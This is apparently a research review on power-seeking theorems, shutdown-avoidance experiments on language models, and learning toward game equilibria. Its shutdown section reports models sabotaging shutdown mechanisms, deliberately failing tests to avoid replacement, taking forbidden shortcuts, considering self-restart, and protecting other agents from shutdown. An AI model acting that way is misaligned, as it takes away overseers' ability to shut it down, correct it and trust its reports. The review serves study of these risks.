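Language models now carry out long tasks on their own, and a model may learn partway through one that somebody plans to switch it off. Omohundro predicted that capable systems would resist, since a system can do little for its objective once it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, because those aims help with so many goals. The thesis doesn't follow from expected-utility maximisation alone, because a maximiser might value being off more than anything else. It also depends on which goals systems are likely to have and what their surroundings allow them to do.

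Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Their main result concerns policies, or rules for choosing actions, that achieve the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future. They represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

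### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can move to any one of three end states, where it stays forever. Only the end state affects its long-run average reward. If the rewards of the four end states (including shutdown) are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. There is therefore a 75% chance that the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 end states besides shutdown, the chance would be 99%.

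The theorem doesn't require a probability distribution. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. The theorem applies when one set of end states contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. (The sets also must not overlap with the agent's other long-run options.) For any starting reward function, at least as many arrangements then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. X alone is a copy of shutdown, because both are single states where the agent stays, so the set of X, Y and Z contains a copy of shutdown and two other states.

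Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could achieve across a range of goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, and one about to choose between X, Y and Z has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three random draws averages 3/4. "Seeking power" here means moving to where the agent could do well on more goals. It need not involve taking power from anyone else, and Turner and colleagues leave open when it would.

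The figure of three in four depends heavily on the rewards and on what the agent can do:

| Small case | How often the best policy avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Four independent rewards between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| The agent cares only about the next step | 50% |
| X, Y and Z always have the same reward as each other | 50% |
| Shutdown's reward is between 0 and 2 | 37.5% |
| Carrying on fails half the time, for a reward of 0 | 37.5% |
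| Shutdown has a reward of 1 and every other state 0 | 0% |

When shutdown's reward can be as high as 2, it is above 1 half the time, which makes shutdown the best option. The other half of the time, all four options are equally likely to be best, so shutdown is best 5/8 of the time in total. When shutdown's reward has the same range as the others but carrying on might fail, the agent compares shutdown with half of the best reward among X, Y and Z. That half averages 3/8, so shutdown's reward falls below it with probability 3/8.

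An agent that gets 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else is consistent with the theorem, because three of the four arrangements of its rewards put the 1 on something other than shutdown. But someone who used the theorem to predict this agent's behaviour would be wrong every time. The theorem counts all arrangements equally, but developers don't choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how hard the engineering is, which the theorem doesn't cover.

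The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. If the agent could choose between three forms of shutdown and valued each differently, each side would have three end states, and the agent would avoid shutdown only half the time.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

To apply the theorem to a trained system, we have to assume that the system's policy is optimal, that its goal is a fair sample from the rearrangements, and that we know the environment well enough to count its end states. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the environment.

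*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Suppose an agent can shut down or go to X, Y or Z, and some reward function leads it to shut down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and X, the agent goes to X instead, and the same holds for Y and Z. Each arrangement of rewards that leads to shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, and no two of these arrangements share a partner, so arrangements that avoid shutdown outnumber the others by at least three to one. This argument works for any procedure that we can redirect by swapping rewards, a property called retargetability. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a simple learner that tries actions partly at random and then sticks with whichever seems best has this property.

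A system that accepts shutdown under every reward function is not retargetable in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It also matters whether the rewards are for outcomes or for actions. Suppose that four of the five possible opening moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* are fatal. An agent rewarded for final outcomes will usually choose the safe move, because far more outcomes are possible if it survives. But if the rewards are for the moves themselves, at least four fifths of the ways to arrange them lead the agent to a fatal move. A language model may have learned habits of action, such as obeying direct instructions, as well as preferences between outcomes. We would need to know which of these determines its response to shutdown before using the theorem to predict that response.

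Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, isn't good enough to leave the game's first room, so no reward function can send it anywhere else, while Go-Explore, a later one, can reach rewards throughout the game. Their speculation seems right, since developers want methods they can use for any task. But developers also want some behaviour to stay the same across tasks, and a training method could let them choose what a system works on while reliably teaching it to accept shutdown.

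Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the assumption about goals by considering only goals that fit what the agent did in training. More than one goal can fit. For example, researchers trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what it did. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

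Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action leads to a shutdown state that is also new. The rewards of unseen states didn't affect training, so we can rearrange them and the goal will still fit. By the same swapping argument, if the agent could keep returning to any of n other states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit would lead it to avoid shutdown. The proof also requires that the agent cares enough about the future and that no state has a negative reward. If the agent lost a point with every further step, shutting down immediately might be best.

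This result replaces the original assumption about goals with two others, that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks one at random from those that fit. The second is doubtful. Neural networks usually carry over what they have learned to similar situations, so training a system to accept shutdown in a thousand settings probably affects what it does in the next one. Suppose this acceptance carries over with probability 0.9 and the goal is otherwise random. The system then avoids shutdown 7.5% of the time if there are three states besides shutdown, and 9.9% of the time if there are 99. How well the training generalises matters far more here than how many options the system has.

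### What random goals do and don't predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with random goals would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. The bias against chance arises because a gamble averages over several outcomes, which makes it less likely to be the best option or the worst. If an agent with independent utilities between 0 and 1 can have A, have B, or toss a coin between C and D, it chooses the coin about 29% of the time instead of a third. The bias towards preserving desires is more controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

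Gallow concludes that these biases give little support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. This is compatible with the three-in-four result, which is an example of the bias towards more choices. But an agent that fights its operators to stay on may leave a great deal to chance, so the bias against leaving things to chance can counteract the bias towards more choices. This is why the agent in the small case resisted only 37.5% of the time when carrying on was likely to fail.

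Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the claim that doesn't depend on Markov decision processes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes, whatever it wants. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no possible utility function, and almost never makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, these agents are more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, they almost certainly choose it, and would accept some risk to get it. Survival is usually the more powerful option, because an agent that is still running can always do nothing.

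But in most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option, Veto, lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Another, Boost, lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

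| | Expected utility of Veto | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome (0) and likes the rest (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome (1) and no other (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which option gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts much more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any utility function. He expects it to predict relatively little if future systems exist among many others of similar strength, where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

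Both arguments narrow the claim that random goals often favour keeping options open, without refuting it. They limit it to cases where keeping options open involves little risk or sacrifice, or where the potential gain is enormous. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Experiments on shutdown

To test whether the theorem applies to a model, we could vary the model's goal and keep everything else the same. For example, we could run the small case four times, changing the goal each time so that a different end state is best. A retargetable agent would shut down when shutdown was best and carry on the other three times. A model that avoided shutdown all four times would have an aversion to shutdown itself, and one that accepted it all four times would probably be following a rule. The theorem covers neither of these, though the aversion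 would be at least as worrying as the behavior it does cover.

Most experiments instead measure how often models resist, which tests only the theorem's conclusion. Even this test is inexact, because "most" in the theorem refers to goals, while experimenters count attempts. A model that resists in a quarter of its attempts therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem's prediction.

In an experiment by Palisade Research, a safety research group, a message warned models working through maths problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counts anything except immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance. The model complied in 7% of attempts at first, and in 84% when the researchers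 instructed it in advance to allow a shutdown. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 attempts, even if they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers.

The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions are a simpler explanation for the resistance than a drive to survive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A commenter objected that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts, and that clearer instructions merely outweigh this reasoning. Another replied that we should distinguish avoiding shutdown because it would interfere with a particular task from a general tendency to self-preservation produced by training. The experiment supports at most the first of these.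 We can predict that an agent told to finish some maths problems will try to do so, even without a theorem about most goals.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether models act for instrumental reasons. Ten models did seven office-style computing jobs, each with an official route and a shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. They took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 attempts, and two Gemini models were responsible for two thirds of those cases. When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the official route raised the rate from about 2% to 18%. When it was permitted, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the job and 0.5% if it didn't. Emphasising how much was at stake made almost no difference.

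This is good evidence for one of the theorem's ingredients, that usefulness affects what models do. But as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note, the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm instrumental convergence, because that thesis is about a wide range of final goals.

Resistance was much more common when a person left the decision to the model. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person asks a model to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up computing power, and then stays silent. Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. This broad count includes protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the person, but in 70% of the episodes counted, the outcome the person needed never happened. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models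 faced the same scenarios, so differences in the options open to them can't explain this range, but differences in training probably do.

Zhang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' theorem as a reason to expect self-preservation, but their results suggest several causes. Two of the results look like concern for the model's own fate. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode reduced the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%. Models also deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when it had no such consequence. However, a coding agent that had to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Models were also at least as likely to resist a cost cut that would remove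 an ordinary tool as one that would remove the model itself.

An incident at OpenAI is similarly ambiguous. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal research assistant that learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, decided against it, and instead saved handover notes, warned the researchers, asked them for a missing access key, and then moved its working environment. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, did not consider this misalignment, but warned that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The model's actions are consistent with a goal of staying running and with a goal of continuing the research.

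*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes experiments by researchers at two University of California campuses in which models disobeyed instructions so that other AI agents wouldn't be shut down. The power-seeking theorems are about an agent protecting its own options, so they give no reason to expect this unless the other agent is useful to the model. The models may instead have learned this behavior from human writing, in which people often protect their colleagues and fictional robots protect each other.

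## Do learning systems reach equilibrium?

When several AI systems interact, such as bidders in an auction, game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each system plays a best response to the others. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may choose at random. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, showing heads half the time, because a player who favours one side can be exploited by the opponent.

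Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. A pencil balanced on its tip is also in equilibrium, but we don't expect to find one. Whether players who meet repeatedly will learn to reach an equilibrium, as economists often say they will, depends on the game, on what the players know about each other and on how they learn.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

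In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied players who gradually adjust their strategies. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most rules economists have proposed are uncoupled, and so is training a network purely on its own reward. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium.

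One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a ring, each with two actions, and each wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent between the two actions only if player 1 chooses the first action 52% of the time. In the new equilibrium, player 1 is at 52% and the others are still at 50%. A learning rule that settles at equilibrium in the new game must keep player 1 at 52% when the others are at 50%. But player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs and can't tell the two games apart, so the rule must do the same in the original game. The same reasoning applies to every player and to any percentage close to 50. So no player's own rule returns them to 50% after a small disturbance, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium can't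 be stable without this.

This result covers smooth, deterministic rules that react only to the current strategies. Uncoupled rules can still work in particular families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so each player can work out the other's payoffs from its own. The result also doesn't cover rules that use randomness and memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that uses both. If no player changed action between the last two rounds, and a player's own action was a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises (a pure equilibrium), play will eventually reach one and stay there.

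This is closer to trying combinations on a lock than to what most people mean by learning. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, random play hits the equilibrium in about one round out of 1,024, and the players have to hit it twice in a row. That takes about a million rounds with ten players and about a trillion with twenty.

Rules that use only the last round of play can't always reach a pure equilibrium in games with three or more players, even when one exists. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players, a simple rule of this kind succeeds in nearly all games that have one. The games that arise in practice may not be typical, though, and the same caveat applies to the theorems about random goals and shutdown.

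### Equilibria that are hard to find

Even someone who knows all the payoffs in a game may be unable to work out an equilibrium. For two players, one method is to guess which actions each player uses and then solve for the probabilities. With 10 actions each, there are about a million combinations to try, and with 20 each, about a trillion. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and other researchers soon extended the result to two-player games. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe none exists (P ≠ PPAD).

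If no fast method can find an equilibrium in every game, then AI systems can't reach equilibrium quickly in every game, however they learn, because we could use a simulation of them as such a method. This limit concerns the worst case, so learning could still be fast in some games, including all two-player zero-sum games, and slow in the rest.

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit, which holds regardless of how much the players know or how fast they can compute. It applies to any continuous rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones, without randomness or memory. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all possible strategies doesn't, a continuous rule can't draw the whole space onto the loop,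 just as a rubber sheet can't be pressed onto its own rim without tearing. So from some starting points, play must cycle, settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium, or move away from an equilibrium. They prove a similar result for approximate equilibria.

The theorem sets a demanding standard for convergence. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that a trivial rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Under this rule, players move straight toward one equilibrium chosen in advance. In the game with the loop, the rule fails the theorem's standard only because it moves players away from the other equilibria. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and in those games the rule meets the theorem's standard too.

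To follow this rule, the players must know where the equilibrium is before they start. Biggar and colleagues prove that even one step is as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself, because the step's direction defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy. They conjecture that if any rule with easily computed steps always reached equilibrium, then P would equal PPAD. They have proved versions of this for some families of rules, but the general conjecture is open. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it. The main obstacle to learning equilibria therefore seems to be the difficulty of computing them.

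### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Learning rules can meet a weaker standard in every game. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done with the best single fixed action in hindsight. If the agent chose aₜ in round t and the others chose bₜ, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over a of [ u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T) ] − [ u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T) ],

where u is the agent's payoff. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero whatever the others do. Several simple rules have this property, and they don't need to know anyone else's payoffs.

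A player can have low regret and still do badly. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, two players who cooperate for 100 rounds earn 200 points each. Each has a regret of 100, because constant defection would have earned 300 if the other player had still cooperated every round. Two no-regret learners will end up defecting almost all the time and earn about half as much as the cooperators.

If every player has low regret, their joint play approaches what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose a player's average regret is at most ε. Then for every fixed action a,

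average of u(a, bₜ) ≤ average of u(aₜ, bₜ) + ε.

Suppose a referee picks one of the recorded rounds at random and has everyone repeat what they did in it. The left-hand side of the inequality is the player's expected payoff from committing to action a before the referee picks, and the right-hand side is the player's expected payoff from going along, plus ε. If the inequality holds for every player and ε shrinks to zero, nobody gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action, which is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium.

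Coarse correlated equilibrium is a much weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium. Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting in a corridor. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they block each other. A robot can also keep right while flashing a light, which only lowers its own payoff by 0.1. If both robots alternate between keeping left and keeping right with the light on, they average 0.95 per round. A robot that always took the same action would have averaged at most 0.5, because the other robot switches sides every round. So neither robot has any regret, and their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet both flash a useless light half the time, which never happens in a Nash equilibrium. Knowing only that some AI systems have low regret therefore doesn't rule out that they regularly choose an action that is worse than another one, whatever the other systems do.

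### Matching pennies, round by round

Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret rule. Each player keeps a weight for every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well that action would have done. Here the factor is e raised to half the action's expected payoff.

Suppose Row starts by showing heads 60% of the time and Column 50%. Column wants the coins to differ, so heads has an expected payoff of −0.2 for Column and tails +0.2. Column multiplies the two weights by 0.905 and 1.105, which lowers the probability of heads to 45%. Row's two actions would have done equally well against Column's 50%, so Row changes nothing. The next rounds go as follows, with the last column giving the straight-line distance from the equilibrium in percentage points:

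| Round | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Distance from 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 57.6% | 40.1% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 52.7% | 36.5% | 13.7 |
| 5 | 46.0% | 35.3% | 15.2 |
| 6 | 38.8% | 37.2% | 17.0 |

Each player responds sensibly to what the other has just done, and their strategies spiral away from equilibrium. Column shifts towards tails because Row favours heads, then Row shifts towards tails to match Column, and by round 6 Column has begun to shift back towards heads.

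The players' average strategies do approach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, because average regret approaches zero when players adjust in small enough steps over a long enough time. Suppose Row has averaged v points per round, so Column has averaged −v, and each has an average regret of at most 0.01. Then no fixed action would earn Row more than v + 0.01 against Column's average strategy, and none would earn Column more than −v + 0.01 against Row's. If both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy.

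But an opponent plays against the current strategy, not the average. Someone who took Column's place in round 6 and knew Row's probabilities could show heads and win 0.22 points per round on average. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that in zero-sum games, play under no-regret rules can cycle, diverge or become chaotic while its time average converges. Under other rules, such as optimistic mirror descent, the strategies themselves converge in these games. Outside zero-sum games, even the average may not be an equilibrium. The robots in the corridor keep left half the time on average, but if they chose sides independently with those probabilities, they would block each other in half their meetings.

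### Early tests of language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of language models of that time, including GPT-4. In the main tests, the models were told after each round how well every action would have done. In most cases their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, both when payoffs changed arbitrarily and when models played repeated games with each other. But in some simple cases, GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

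Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the low regret in the successful cases. Suppose an agent choosing between two actions always picks the one with the better record so far. An adversary can give that action 0 points and the other 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the agent has nothing, but the two actions have 100 points between them, so the agent would have earned at least 50 by always choosing the better one. The agent can avoid this by adding random noise to the records before comparing them, a no-regret rule known as follow-the-perturbed-leader. Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to imitate people who choose in roughly this noisy way would follow the same rule. Their explanation depends on a hypothetical account of how the people who wrote the training data made choices.

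They also designed a training penalty based directly on regret. It needs no examples of correct choices, and it helped in the cases where models had failed. They did not claim to have settled whether language models are no-regret learners. No finite set of trials could settle this, because the definition covers every possible sequence of payoffs. Some later work has tested whether language models can work out an opponent's strategy and plan against it, which is harder than keeping regret low.

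### Learning what the opponent will do

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn in this way can reach equilibrium. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule during play, and always chooses a best response to them. The theorem requires these beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that a player never gives zero probability to something that can actually happen. The players' predictions then become accurate, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

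In 1997 John Nachbar objected that these requirements often conflict. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and estimates it from past rounds. Each player adapts to the estimate, so neither plays with a fixed probability, and each has ruled out the other's actual strategy. If they allow for opponents who adapt in this way, their own best responses become more complicated and may again be strategies the other has ruled out. Nachbar showed that players often can't have beliefs that let them learn each other's strategies while also best responding after every possible history of play.

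Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that the conflict can be partly avoided if players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after histories that never occur. But the conflict remains in games where every player would get less by announcing an action in advance than the lowest payoff the others could otherwise force on them. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both games of this kind. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads loses a point every round, while one who randomises evenly breaks even on average.

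*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends these proofs to language models. The earlier theorems require exact best responses, and language models choose too randomly for that. Kang assumes that a model draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. If the beliefs give the hypotheses probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the model loses at most 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) compared with the best response to its beliefs as a whole. For two hypotheses, this bound is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%. It approaches zero as evidence builds up in favour of one hypothesis.

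Kang proves that agents of this kind eventually play in a way that is close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, on these assumptions:

- They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kang cites studies suggesting that language models do this approximately when the data come from a stable source.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponent, and the opponent's true strategy is on the menu.
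- Evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response.
- Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.
- The game goes on indefinitely, and everyone sees all past actions.
- The game is not in the class that defeated Norman's approach, so the theorem doesn't cover matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors.

The requirement about the menu is the hardest to accept. The opponent is also a learner, so its true strategy includes drawing hypotheses and changing its plans. A short menu of rules such as "always defect" or "cooperate until the other defects" doesn't obviously contain such a strategy. This looks like Nachbar's objection again, and Kang avoids it by assumption.

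The conclusion is also less specific than it sounds, because repeated games usually have many equilibria. In Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. Once the first 200 rounds are over, each round is followed by another with probability 0.75, so a player can expect four more rounds, counting the current one. If any defection would make both players defect from then on, continuing to cooperate is worth 12 and defecting now is worth 5, so cooperating is an equilibrium, but so is defecting in every round. We could therefore prove that two AI systems will reach some equilibrium and still not know whether they will cooperate.

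### Kang's experiments

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games: a coordination game in which the two players prefer different outcomes, the prisoner's dilemma, a contest between shops over promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may stop working, and a market where sellers may offer poor quality. Two copies of the model played each other, with 20 runs per game. One version chose actions directly, with its reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to it. A third inferred which strategy from a menu the opponent was using, and software simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

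Kang then checked what the players were doing in rounds 190 to 200.

| | Chooses directly | Predicts the next move | Infers a strategy and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs unknown | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

The first row is an easy test because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so two players tossing coins would score 50%. The second row is a harder test, and the large gap between the methods there supports Kang's claim that looking one move ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

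This is weaker evidence that language models reach such equilibria on their own. The prompts described the cooperative pattern and encouraged each player to expect the other to follow it, so, as Kang acknowledges, the experiment tests whether the players can carry out a suggested plan. The software, not the model, worked out the best response. Both players were copies of one model with the same method and menu, which makes the assumption about the menu much easier to satisfy than for systems from different developers. The experiments included no independently built agents, though Kang presents the result as a promising sign for markets in which such agents trade with each other.

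### Strong play that is far from equilibrium

Go is a zero-sum game for two players who see the whole board, so it avoids most of the difficulties above. If the scoring rules prevent draws, one colour can force a win. A program that played an equilibrium strategy and took each colour equally often would therefore win at least half its games against any opponent.

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human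 experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

In self-play, a program practices against opponents that play as it does. If none of them attacks a ring of stones in this way, training won't correct the mistake, though the program can keep improving against itself and against people. Its record against ordinary opponents is then weak evidence of how it would do against one that had studied it.

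Attempts to fix the weakness had only partly worked by 2024. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

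## Do language models play games as equilibrium theory predicts?

A language model may have to play a game it has only just read about, unlike a Go program, which practises a single game. To test this, researchers describe the options and payoffs in a prompt and ask for a move. In repeated games, they add each round's result to the next prompt. They then compare the moves with those predicted by an equilibrium or by a theory of imperfect players. The same moves can look rational or random depending on which comparison they use.

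### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is how often a model picks an equilibrium action. When the equilibrium is to choose at random, researchers instead compare how often the model picks each action with the equilibrium frequencies. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play single rounds of rock-paper-scissors against itself, 100 games with each of seven prompts. In equilibrium, each player plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. GPT-4o-mini played rock 77% of the time on average, paper 12% and scissors 11%. When one prompt told it to choose randomly, it played rock 90% of the time.

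Exploitability measures how much such a bias could help an opponent. In a zero-sum game, it is how much more than the equilibrium payoff the opponent could win by knowing the player's probabilities. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who always shows paper beats GPT-4o-mini 77% of the time and loses 11% of the time, for an average gain of 0.66 per round. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, estimated a model's probabilities by asking it the same question many times. When Llama 2 (70B) simply picked a move, its strategies were easy to exploit. They became harder to exploit when the researchers had it respond to its own earlier strategies and tested the responses in simulated games.

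Other measures assume that players make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always. The usual version gives the probability of action a as

P(a) = exp(λ U(a)) / [ exp(λ U(a)) + exp(λ U(b)) + … ],

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the others choose, and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The number λ, often called the rationality parameter, determines how strongly payoffs affect choices. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the probability of defecting is 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)).

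| λ | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Researchers estimate λ by running this calculation backwards. A model that defects in 88% of its games gets an estimate of about 2. If we multiplied all the payoffs by 100 and the model behaved as before, the estimate would drop to 0.02, so we can't compare estimates between games with different payoffs. The estimate also depends on sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. And since λ can't be negative, a model that always cooperates, and is therefore perfectly predictable, gets an estimate of 0, the same as one that chooses by tossing a coin.

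Level-k models classify players by how many steps they reason about the others. In the game usually used to illustrate this, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37 and cites a 2025 study in which frontier models guessed about 18, which would put the models between levels 2 and 3. But a player's level depends on what they expect of the others as well as on how far they can reason. Against people who average 37, the best guess is about 25, so a sophisticated player who knows the opponents well may look like someone who reasons only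 a step or two.

### Repeated games between language models

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games with each other. Each game lasted ten rounds and had two players, each with two options. The researchers labelled the options F and J to avoid suggestive names. The models scored well in games resembling the prisoner's dilemma and worse in games where the players had to coordinate.

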